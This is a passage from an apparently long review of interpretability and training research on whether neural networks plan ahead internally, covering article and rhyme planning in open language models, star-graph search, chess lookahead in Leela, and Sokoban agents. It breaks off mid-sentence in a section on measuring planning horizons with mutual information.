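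Hanna and Ameisen consider two explanations that don't involve planning. The first is that the "accountant" features happen to promote "an" directly. To test this, they changed those features while holding all the others fixed, so the change couldn't pass through the features for "an". The effects became much weaker, which is evidence against this explanation. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. This is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found similar planning features.

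The mid-sized models seem to fail so often at least partly because they don't activate the planned word strongly enough in time, even though they have the mechanism for using it. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer features for the planned word were active than when they correctly wrote "an".

The same models plan less well in other languages. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6, and the models had few planning features to change. Chinese puts a measure word before a counted noun, much as English does in "four head of cattle". When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another, the measure word changed to match in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% at best. They had only ten sentences for this test. They conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with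 common tasks where planning lowers the training loss most.

Maar and colleagues found effects on articles in much smaller models. They steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters at the end of a question, for example to push the answer from "whale" towards "elephant". All 23 then wrote "an" more often and "a" less often. This test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's, in which the model has to give "an" a higher probability than "a" without steering. In Maar and colleagues' test, raising the probability of "an" from 5% to 20% (invented numbers) would count as an effect.

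A steering vector is also less specific than a feature. This one contains every average difference between questions about elephants and questions about whales, which could include a separate signal to write "an". Maar and colleagues tried to address this problem in Gemma-3-27B. One of their questions asked how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they put "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the vector must have carried some information about the number. But across all the test questions, steering changed the number at most 9% of the time. The vector might also have carried the verb and the number as two unrelated signals.

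### Rhyming without much planning

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets, where the planned word is further away. They had the Qwen-3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. The larger models share a circuit in which the rhyme has little influence on the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to the approaching line ending become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. This attention picks up the sound of the rhyme, which helps select the last word.

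Changing these features had the expected effects. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the near-the-end features early in the line, models above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two words too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the features, these models rhymed less than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. This circuit resembles the improvisation that the Anthropic researchers had expected to find in Haiku.

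The rhyme's sound is nevertheless present at the end of the first line, so it could act as a plan. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original sound at that point and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% counting near-rhymes that share its vowel. The rest of the line changed too. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the steered line diverged from the original earlier than a randomly resampled line did.

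Steering can change every word of a line without making the line suit the new rhyme better than other endings. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model finish them while they kept steering it. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so the changed words hadn't made that rhyme more likely.

They did find signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening a word's feature in ordinary prose sometimes produced a phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of attempts produced the word in a coherent sentence whose earlier wording had changed to fit it.

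Nainani and colleagues tried the original carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features passed their test for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final token, where sounds such as "et" and the idea of compulsion in "had to grab" seem to have combined to select the word.

The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to arrange digits into the largest possible number, and its solution began by sorting them. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote the first word of the solution, "digits". When this feature was suppressed, the model began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests.

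Nainani and colleagues give another, less convincing example, which involves a formula for tetrahedral numbers that contains the factor (n+2). They trace the plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the prompt. But a hidden state can't depend on later words. If "find" comes before "tetrahedral", as it would in an instruction to find the nth tetrahedral number, the feature can't represent a plan for that formula. Suppressing it may instead have changed how the model processed the rest of the prompt.

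### Testing the words in between

Maar and colleagues use a more sensitive test of whether the earlier words in a line lead up to its rhyme. In one of their couplets, the first line ends in "brick" and the model continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model fill in the missing last word. It now has no rhyme to match, so if it still tends to choose words that rhyme with "brick", the rest of the line must make those words more likely. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they count how often the model chooses words from other rhyme families.

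All the models scored above chance, including those with only 1 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues also steered the models at a single token towards a different rhyme. The steered lines favoured the new rhyme about as much as unsteered lines favoured their own rhymes. For example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They therefore call internal planning a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

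This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, but the two tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished the lines, and a strong push towards the new rhyme could have hidden a small contribution from the words. They also had the model finish the steered lines without steering, but the first line could still suggest the original rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed both influences.

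The words in a line can make its rhyme likely even if the model did not plan the rhyme. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and so are the lines that follow them, which makes "light" a likely ending. Steering reduces this problem because the first line was written for a different rhyme. It may not remove the problem, since the steering vector is an average over first lines that end in words like "night" and "light" and could carry some of their subject matter.

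The regeneration test also doesn't show when the rhyme began to influence the line. The line would pass even if the model wrote "golden" only because "light" was coming next. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the influence to two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. In four couplets, copying only these heads' steered outputs into an ordinary run recovered 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the next word. But the heads usually made a difference only towards the end of the line, much like those Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3.

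### The rhyme word and the line break

Maar and colleagues mostly steered models at the last word of the first line, the one that sets the rhyme. This makes it hard to tell planning from improvisation, because steering there can change the rhyme even in a model that doesn't plan. Such a model could write most of the second line without using the rhyme, then attend to the end of the first line and choose a word to match. If the first line ends in "fright" and a researcher replaces the early hidden state there with one from "fear", this model will write "appear" to rhyme with "fear".

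In an early layer, the hidden state at a word mostly records which word it is, so replacing that state is almost the same as editing the prompt. In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui replaced it at layer 1 of a model, and the next line became "and hoped that someone would appear". The replacement could also change the words in between, since a poem about fear may continue differently from one about fright.

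The line break is the same token whichever word comes before it. If replacing the line break's hidden state changes the rhyme while the prompt still ends in "fright", the model must have stored something about the rhyme there and used it later.

| How the model rhymes | Replacing the state at the rhyme word | Replacing the state at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Looks back at the rhyme word near the end of the line | Changes the rhyme | No effect |
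| Chooses a rhyme at the rhyme word and stores it there | Changes the rhyme | No effect |
| Stores the rhyme at the line break and uses it from there | Changes the rhyme, but only in early layers | Changes the rhyme, from the layer where the model stores it |

The second row is a reason to be cautious about negative results. A model that stores its plan at the rhyme word would show no effect at the line break, even though it planned before starting the second line. A researcher could test for such a plan by changing a later layer at the rhyme word to try to switch the ending from "rabbit" to "habit". Both words rhyme with "grab it", so a switch between them couldn't result from changing the rhyme sound the model took from the prompt.

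Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes on the first word of the second line. The rhyme comes an average of eight tokens after the line break, but on ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

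They then replaced the hidden states at one position, in every layer, with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the new line used the other poem's rhyme.

| Model | Replacing the rhyme word's states | Replacing the line break's states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time, the rhyme word mattered in the early layers, but its effect fell sharply around layer 30 as the effect of the line break rose. At layer 33, changing the line break redirected 63% of the lines (95% interval, 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the test used only five pairs of prompts, with rates ranging from 40% to 90%. A separate steering experiment with more data showed the same shift.

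Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of this information from the rhyme word to the line break. Changing only what these heads copied redirected 57% of the lines, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Changing the outputs of feedforward layers at the line break had no effect. These results suggest that the line break mainly holds a copy of the rhyme's sound, and that the model may not have selected a particular word yet.

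The steering results of Maar and colleagues agree well with this. Among their 23 models, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, and *Where's the Plan?* didn't cover Gemma 2. Gemma-3-27B can also plan from the rhyme word. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to either the line break or the rhyme word, the model could still plan using the other, and it did badly only when they blocked both. It also scored about as well on their measures of planning when they steered at the line break as when they steered at the rhyme word. Gemma-3-27B is therefore the open model with the strongest evidence of planning in couplets.

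In models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin found that interventions at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. Replacing the hidden state there in every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. When Jacopin injected a feature for a rhyming word at the line break, the model wrote that word at the start of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first presented related steering results as a replication of the Anthropic finding. A correction in July narrowed the claim because the steering had worked only at the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyming word, where it can change the next word directly without any plan.

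### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Place of the intervention | Effect in couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Changed the last word and the words leading up to it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | End of the first line | Changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, without better preparation for it |
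| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Rhyme word or line break | Changed the rhyme and the words before it in all models, but at the line break only in two sizes of Gemma |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Rhyme word or line break | Changed the rhyme at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Any position with a candidate feature | No planning in the carrot couplet |
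| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Line break | Almost none |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Maar and colleagues count a small shift in the words before the rhyme as planning, so they find it everywhere. Hanna and Ameisen accept that the larger Qwen-3 models meet the forward condition, but do not accept that they meet the backward one. Nainani and colleagues look for features that point to the particular word the model later writes, so their method could miss a plan that specifies only a sound.

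The effect on earlier words may also be weak in open models because they mostly plan for a sound rather than a specific word. A model that has planned "rabbit" can prepare for it with a hungry animal, but planning only for an ending such as "-abbit" or "-ight" leaves much less to prepare for. Maar and colleagues found that their steering was much better at changing the sound than at choosing between "night" and "light". At the line break, it changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may need larger models, such as Haiku.

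Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and makes almost no use of the line break. Ma and Rui don't know what in Gemma's design or training accounts for the difference. A smaller model that rhymes by a different method may do it just as well, so the position of the plan isn't a measure of ability.

The transcoders also differ in size. Anthropic's has 30 million features, while most of Jacopin's have fewer than a million, and a smaller set may lack a feature for the planned word. Missing features could explain why Hanna and Ameisen redirected only 40% of rhymes, since their automatic search missed many of the features for sounds. They can't explain the negative results from replacing whole hidden states, because that method doesn't depend on a transcoder.

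### What each view can claim

Haiku's "rabbit" and Qwen-3's use of "a" and "an" support the view that learning to predict text produces models that plan. The Qwen-3 evidence is especially useful because Hanna and Ameisen also tested versions without instruction tuning, and these did slightly better on "a" and "an". Learning to predict text therefore seems to be enough to produce short plans, without later training on the model's own responses. Later training may still improve planning. Maar and colleagues measured more planning in instruction-tuned models, and Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B did worse than the tuned version mainly on the programming tasks that involved planning.

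The couplet circuits in Qwen-3 fit the view that learned shortcuts are enough. A model can rhyme by looking back near the end of the line, and these models mostly do. Even in Haiku, the step from "carrot" and "grab it" to "rabbit" could be a learned association. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, but nothing shows that the model worked out where each would lead and chose between them. Suppressing the stronger candidate would let the other take over even without such a comparison.

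It is now hard to defend the stronger sceptical claim that models don't represent later words at all before writing them. If Qwen-3 had a rule linking financial records directly to "an", changing the features for "accountant" shouldn't affect whether it writes "a" or "an".

The view that deliberation happens in written steps comes through almost untouched, because neither articles nor rhymes require much depth.

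## Whether networks learn to search, in graphs and in games

Choosing "an" before "accountant" takes only two dependent steps. To test whether training can produce a network that looks further ahead, researchers use puzzles and games where they can tell how many steps a correct first move depends on.

### The star graph

A star graph has a central node with k branches, each a chain of m further nodes. The network receives the connections in random order, with random numbers as names, followed by the centre and a goal. The goal is the last node of one branch, and the network has to name the first node on the way to it. Here is a case with k = 3 and m = 3, where the centre is 7 and the goal is 8:

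1–8, 7–3, 9–4, 7–5, 6–0, 2–9, 7–2, 5–1, 3–6

Node 7, at the centre, connects to 3, 5 and 2. All three branches have the same length, so the connections near the centre don't show which one leads to the goal, and a guess is right a third of the time. The easy method is to work backwards from the goal, node 8. Node 8 connects only to 1, node 1 also connects to 5, and 5 connects to 7, so the answer is 5. Each look-up depends on the result of the previous one, and a longer branch requires more look-ups.

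Each node in the star graph has only one way back towards the start, so tracing back from the goal never involves a choice. The task therefore measures planning depth, and a network can succeed at it without searching in Bush and colleagues' sense. A network that followed every branch outwards and kept the one that reached the goal would come closer to searching.

### How teacher forcing hides the hard step

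In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture, to write the whole path (7, 5, 1, 8 in this example). The models learned up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they picked the right branch about one time in k, the rate expected from guessing.

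Teacher forcing explains this. When the model learns to predict "1", the correct "7, 5" is already in its input, so it can find the connection leading outwards from 5 and copy the node at the other end. The same rule gives "8". Only predicting "5" requires using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. To check that the models used it, they supplied a randomly chosen first node. The models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

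The loss on the first node still rewards a correct answer, but it is hard to learn from because it gives no feedback on individual steps of the trace. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has ten candidate operations, only one of which is right. A four-step trace then has 10,000 possible combinations, and the first node comes out right only if all four operations are right. With feedback on each step, the network would need to try at most 40 operations. The later nodes could have provided that feedback, but once the network can predict them with the cheat, their loss no longer helps it learn to trace back.

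Two changes to the training support this account. When the models had to write the path in reverse, finding each node became a simple look-up, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. In the other, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct path in the input with meaningless tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. The models usually failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they succeeded, learning the nodes near the goal first. A transformer can therefore learn the task, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective.

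Training networks to predict several future tokens can also help. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* finds attention patterns that trace back from the goal in networks trained this way, including an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five branches. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that NextLat, which predicts hidden states, solved every type of star graph tested, while several methods that predict more tokens did not.

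Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but haven't tested, that something similar happens with stories. A novelist may settle a character's backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve. A model can learn to predict the resolution from the backstory and conflict that precede it, so training does less to teach it how the novelist planned the two to fit together.

The accountant sentence avoids the problem because "an" doesn't reveal the profession, so the model still has to learn to infer "accountant" from the description. Teacher forcing should therefore do the most harm where earlier words make later ones easy to predict without the reasoning that produced them.

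### Merging paths

Saparov, Kim and He (2024) got much better results from small transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. Their graphs had one-way connections and less regular shapes, and the network had to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network has to search before it can identify the right branch. Their best training set had equal shares of examples at each lookahead up to 20, and they designed the graphs so that simple shortcuts wouldn't work. After 883 million examples, a six-layer network was almost perfect at every lookahead.

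Six layers are enough because the network can merge paths, much as it could merge neighbouring shuffles. Take a chain of one-way connections from A to I:

| Merges | Furthest node that A's position has recorded as reachable | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 1 |
| 1 | C | 2 |
| 2 | E | 4 |
| 3 | I | 8 |

By the second merge, A's position already records that C is reachable, and C's position records that E is reachable from C. A's position can copy this and advance two steps in one merge. The method works only if the network searches from every node at once, including many that turn out not to matter. It needs few layers but a lot of parallel work.

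Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation by changing attention weights and inputs one at a time. Path-merging explained almost all the examples in the trained networks and none in an untrained one. But the networks didn't always merge the longest paths available. One network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

Theoretical work agrees that depth is not the main obstacle. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct a transformer with L layers, for L of at least 3, that can look ahead

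$$1+2^{L-3}$$

steps, or 33 steps with eight layers. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer can tell which nodes are connected in graphs up to 3ᴸ steps across. Training may not find the weights for this, though.

Whether a network learns to search depends heavily on its training data. When Saparov and colleagues generated graphs at random, nearly all had a lookahead of one or two, and the network trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of five. Ye and colleagues found that a network learned the proper method from graphs within its capacity, but from graphs beyond its capacity it learned a shortcut based on how many connections each node has. Adding harder problems to the training data can therefore make a network worse at looking ahead.

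Saparov and colleagues also found that, with the number of layers fixed at eight, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew. Networks with more parameters didn't learn more reliably. Letting the network write out its search made the task easier, but large graphs remained difficult. All these networks were tiny by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

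### Discovering a method and executing it

The training mixture of Saparov and colleagues let the network solve shallow problems first and then extend the same method. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked what happens without that help. They returned to star graphs and trained each model on a single branch length. The model had to output only the first node, so the Clever Hans cheat was no longer possible. To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

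$$\text{Skill}=\frac{\text{Accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. Xu and colleagues count a branch of m nodes as m steps.

| Model | How it learned the task | Most steps above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
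| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

GPT-5.4 ran with its written reasoning switched off. Without examples, it reached five steps.

The small transformer's success at three steps probably doesn't contradict Bachmann and Nagarajan. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) gives two branches of length five as an example of how small a graph their models could fail on. That length includes the centre, so Xu and colleagues would count it as four steps, where their small transformer also fails.

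Xu and colleagues tried up to 32 layers, more attention heads and larger hidden states, but none of these raised the limit of three steps. In training, the small transformer first learned to name any of the centre's k neighbours, which gives an accuracy of 1/k. After that, it either jumped to nearly perfect answers or started memorising the training graphs. In the successful runs with more branches, attention moved from the goal in the early layers back towards the centre in the later ones.

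Several results suggest that the models have more trouble finding the method than carrying it out. Qwen 3-32B learned nothing when Xu and colleagues trained it directly on six-step graphs. After training only on five-step graphs, it performed above chance on graphs of up to eight steps, and GPT-4o did at least as well. When the training answers included the trace back from the goal, the large models learned to write out 20 steps within about 20 training updates.

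In another experiment, Xu and colleagues taught the small transformer to write out the trace, then removed the written nodes one by one so that it had to do more of the tracing in its hidden states. On graphs with two branches, it learned to trace six steps without writing any down, twice as many as it had learned to trace on its own. With three or more branches, it still failed at four steps, so its capacity does matter once it has learned the method.

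This also explains why mixing easy and hard problems helps so much. In the invented example with ten candidate operations per step, a network that can already trace four steps has only ten possibilities to try for the fifth, while a network that trains only on five-step graphs has 100,000 combinations to try.

The ceilings in the table are rough. A model passes if it beats chance, even narrowly, with any one of five branch counts. At five steps, Qwen 3-32B was almost perfect with four or five branches but no better than chance with two, three or ten. Three branches shouldn't be harder than four, so luck in training probably plays a part, and more attempts might raise the ceiling. GPT-4o trained on only 100 graphs, versus 10,000 for the smaller Qwen models. Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, and it dates from March 2026, so its ceiling of seven steps may understate what the newest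 models can do.

The 20 written steps don't show that writing makes search easy either, because each step back is a look-up with only one possible result. In the written searches of Saparov and colleagues, the network has to choose a direction, remember where it has been and back up from dead ends. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can carry out such a search if it writes down every node it visits, and that it can learn to do so from carefully chosen training data.

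Xu and colleagues see their results as good news for monitoring, since a model that can't form deep plans in its hidden states has to write them down. I find this only partly reassuring, because the limit concerns what models discover when trained on problems of a single depth, and real training data may contain easy and hard versions of the same problem.

### Strong chess without explicit search

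Chess is a less artificial test, because strong play depends on what the opponent will do and the positions are too varied to memorise. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess program that searches through many possible continuations. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion examples.

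The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. The model runs once for each legal move, about 30 times per position, without exploring any continuations. A simple program then plays the move with the highest estimate.

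Versions that chose a move in a single pass were weaker. In a comparison of small models, the one that directly predicted Stockfish's move solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the one that rated every move. Ruoss and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the amount of training data, since each position provides about 30 move ratings but only one best move.

Such results fit amortised computation well, and so does one of the model's weaknesses. In a position where it could force checkmate in either three or five moves, both routes had the top rating. The model may start on one route and switch to the other on the next turn, because it evaluates each position separately and retains nothing from the previous turn. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that Stockfish chooses the move when all of the top five look certain to win.

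Playing strength doesn't show how the network chooses its moves, though. The network might use a huge collection of good rules of thumb, or it might work through a few moves in its layers. Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move still does better, solving 99.8% of the puzzles, but that gap is compatible with both explanations.

### Future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for these calculations in Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with an explicit search. They studied the network alone, which has 15 layers and picks a move in one forward pass. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so each hidden state corresponds to a square on the board.

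In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6. The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They made a small change to each position that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, then copied hidden states from the altered position into the original, one square at a time.

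In the middle layers, the destination square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Replacing its hidden state at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential unrelated square reduced them by only 0.55.

A single attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the later square to the earlier one. When Jenner and colleagues set that one connection to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. When the team blocked the heads that match the piece in the later move, so that the network couldn't use the effects of having that piece on its new square, the log odds fell by at least as much in 60% of puzzles. A probe could identify the later move with 92% accuracy,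 compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

The interventions provide much stronger evidence of lookahead than the probe alone. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles with one clear solution, so the results are little evidence of how the network handles ordinary positions. They also followed a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. The fifth move had a measurable effect in most types of puzzle. The seventh, which is the player's fourth, seemed close to the network's limit, and probes identified it poorly.

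The mechanism also varied with the type of puzzle. The attention head in layer 12 mattered much more when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, as in the knight example. Such captures occur in 83% of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues selected. This looks more like a set of specialised parts that look ahead in particular kinds of position than one general search procedure.

Cruz also reports that the network considers more than one line. In 609 puzzles with an alternative solution, disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. If changing the predicted outcome of one option made the network choose another, that would refute the view that networks rely only on shortcuts. Cruz's experiment comes close to this test, but disturbing a square may weaken a move without changing the network's prediction of what follows. Still, if each move's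 score depends on its likely continuation and the network plays the highest-scoring move, I think the network meets Bush and colleagues' standard, at least for short lines.

### When the network finds the move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's final move doesn't always follow its lookahead. They applied the network's last step to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which move it would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer produced the correct move but the final layer didn't. About half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

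The interventions of Jenner and colleagues gave similar results in these puzzles, so the network was still looking ahead. The correct move usually involved giving up a piece, and the network tended to choose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. In a general set of puzzles, this steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it also made some correct solutions wrong.

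A learned preference for safe moves therefore competes with lookahead inside the same network. A network may fail a puzzle even though it can look far enough ahead to solve it, so finding lookahead in a network doesn't show how often it determines the move. Leela seems to combine the results of search and rules of thumb rather than rely on only one of them.

### More time to think in Sokoban

A Sokoban agent, unlike Leela, can be used to test whether more time improves a plan. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network that learns Sokoban by reinforcement learning, in 2019. It has no built-in planning procedure, yet it rivalled agents that plan with a model of their environment. A recurrent network carries its hidden state from one step to the next, so it can keep computing before it moves. Showing DRC the first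 position ten times before letting it act improved its solve rate by 4.7%.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) finds that some of the benefit of extra time comes from preventing hasty pushes that ruin the level. But the agent typically takes more than six steps before its first push anyway, so it already has some time to think. It also seems to use the extra time to work out more of the solution. The plan that probes read from its hidden states predicted its later actions poorly at first but rapidly became more accurate during the extra steps.

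Bush and colleagues also changed a DRC agent's behavior by altering the plans their probes had found. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces the plans to particular channels of the network, many of which represent a tendency to move in one direction, either soon or much later. The procedure doesn't closely resemble a textbook search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found that the agent's benefit from extra time was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

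Among the networks discussed here, the evidence of learned planning is most complete for DRC. It forms a plan before acting, improves the plan with more computation, and acts differently when someone changes the plan.

### What carries over to language models

These studies refute the general claim that training can produce only shortcuts. They don't show that language models search, and Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from Leela. Leela's network learned from the results of a search, and every square can exchange information with every other. DRC learned from rewards for solving Sokoban levels and can keep reusing its layers while time allows. An ordinary language model, by contrast, pretrains on text written by people and has a fixed number of layers between one token and the next. The Sokoban results are more relevant to looped models,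 which can also compute for longer without producing more text.

The main networks of Saparov and colleagues also differed from language models in their attention. In a language model, the position for an early connection in a list can't read the later ones, which makes merging paths harder. The main networks didn't have this restriction, but Saparov and colleagues also tried networks that did, and these had the same trouble with larger graphs. The results were also similar when they replaced the connections with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", though these were still far simpler than ordinary prose.

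The results of Xu and colleagues apply more directly, since most of their models are language models. Their star graphs contain no clues except the connections. Real text usually contains many other clues, such as a familiar type of problem or a standard first step in a proof. A model may therefore do well on a real task that seems to need ten steps of lookahead while looking only two or three steps ahead.

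Training data probably matters for language models too. Human text contains problems of many depths, as a good curriculum does, and often includes the written working. But if deep problems are as rare in text as they are among random graphs, pretraining will mostly teach shallow lookahead. I expect a language model to look several steps ahead in its hidden states on kinds of problem that were common in its training data at every level of difficulty, and to manage far fewer steps on unfamiliar kinds. Reinforcement learning could provide more of the hard problems, but it usually lets the model write out its reasoning, which reduces the pressure to learn to reason internally.

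## How far ahead internal representations reach

In a couplet, the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break. Other researchers have looked much further ahead, for signs of the next paragraph, later events in a story, or a program that a coding agent will finish dozens of steps later. Most of them train a probe on hidden states and check whether it predicts what the model later writes. The strength of this evidence depends on which simpler predictor the probe outperformed. Few of these studies test whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

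### From the next few tokens to the whole response

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues recovered information about several upcoming tokens from a single hidden state. They didn't call this planning, as Hanna and Ameisen point out. In *ParaScopes* (2025), Pochinkov tries to reconstruct a model's next paragraph from its current hidden states, and accepts any method that does better than chance. Hanna and Ameisen object that Pochinkov treats successful decoding as planning, but *ParaScopes* examines only what a decoder can recover and sets aside whether models truly plan.

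Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, took hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and predicted six properties of the whole response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that a story would feature
- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be right
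- whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts

The probes did better than random guessing on all the classification tasks, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the real values. The probes also worked on datasets they hadn't been trained on, though less accurately. The models were much worse at stating the same information. When Dong and colleagues asked base models to estimate the length of their own responses, their estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths.

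Dong and colleagues call this response planning, but random guessing is a weak baseline. Anyone can tell from the prompts alone that "Explain the causes of the First World War" will get a longer answer than "What is the capital of Peru?" In their experiments, the models always picked the most likely token, so the prompt completely determined the response. The hidden states therefore can't contain more information about the response than the prompt does, though they may hold it in a form that is easier to use. Testing whether the model has done some of the work in advance would require comparing the probe with a good predictor that reads only the prompt.

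Dong and colleagues also tracked two of the properties as the model wrote. The probes were accurate at first, got worse in the middle of the response and improved again towards the end. The researchers suggest that the model first outlines its response, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the overall plan. But they had trained the probes on hidden states from the prompt, so the dip could instead mean that the model represents the same information differently once it is writing. The later improvement is less surprising, because by then the text contains more clues.

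Xu et al. (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, use similar probes to study how far ahead a model's internal representations reach within a written chain of thought.

### Measuring the horizon with mutual information

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use their compressed codes in place of a probe for each property. One code summarises all the hidden states from a prompt, except those of the last layer. Another summarises the last hidden state at a later position, which determines the token the model writes there. The researchers count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information:

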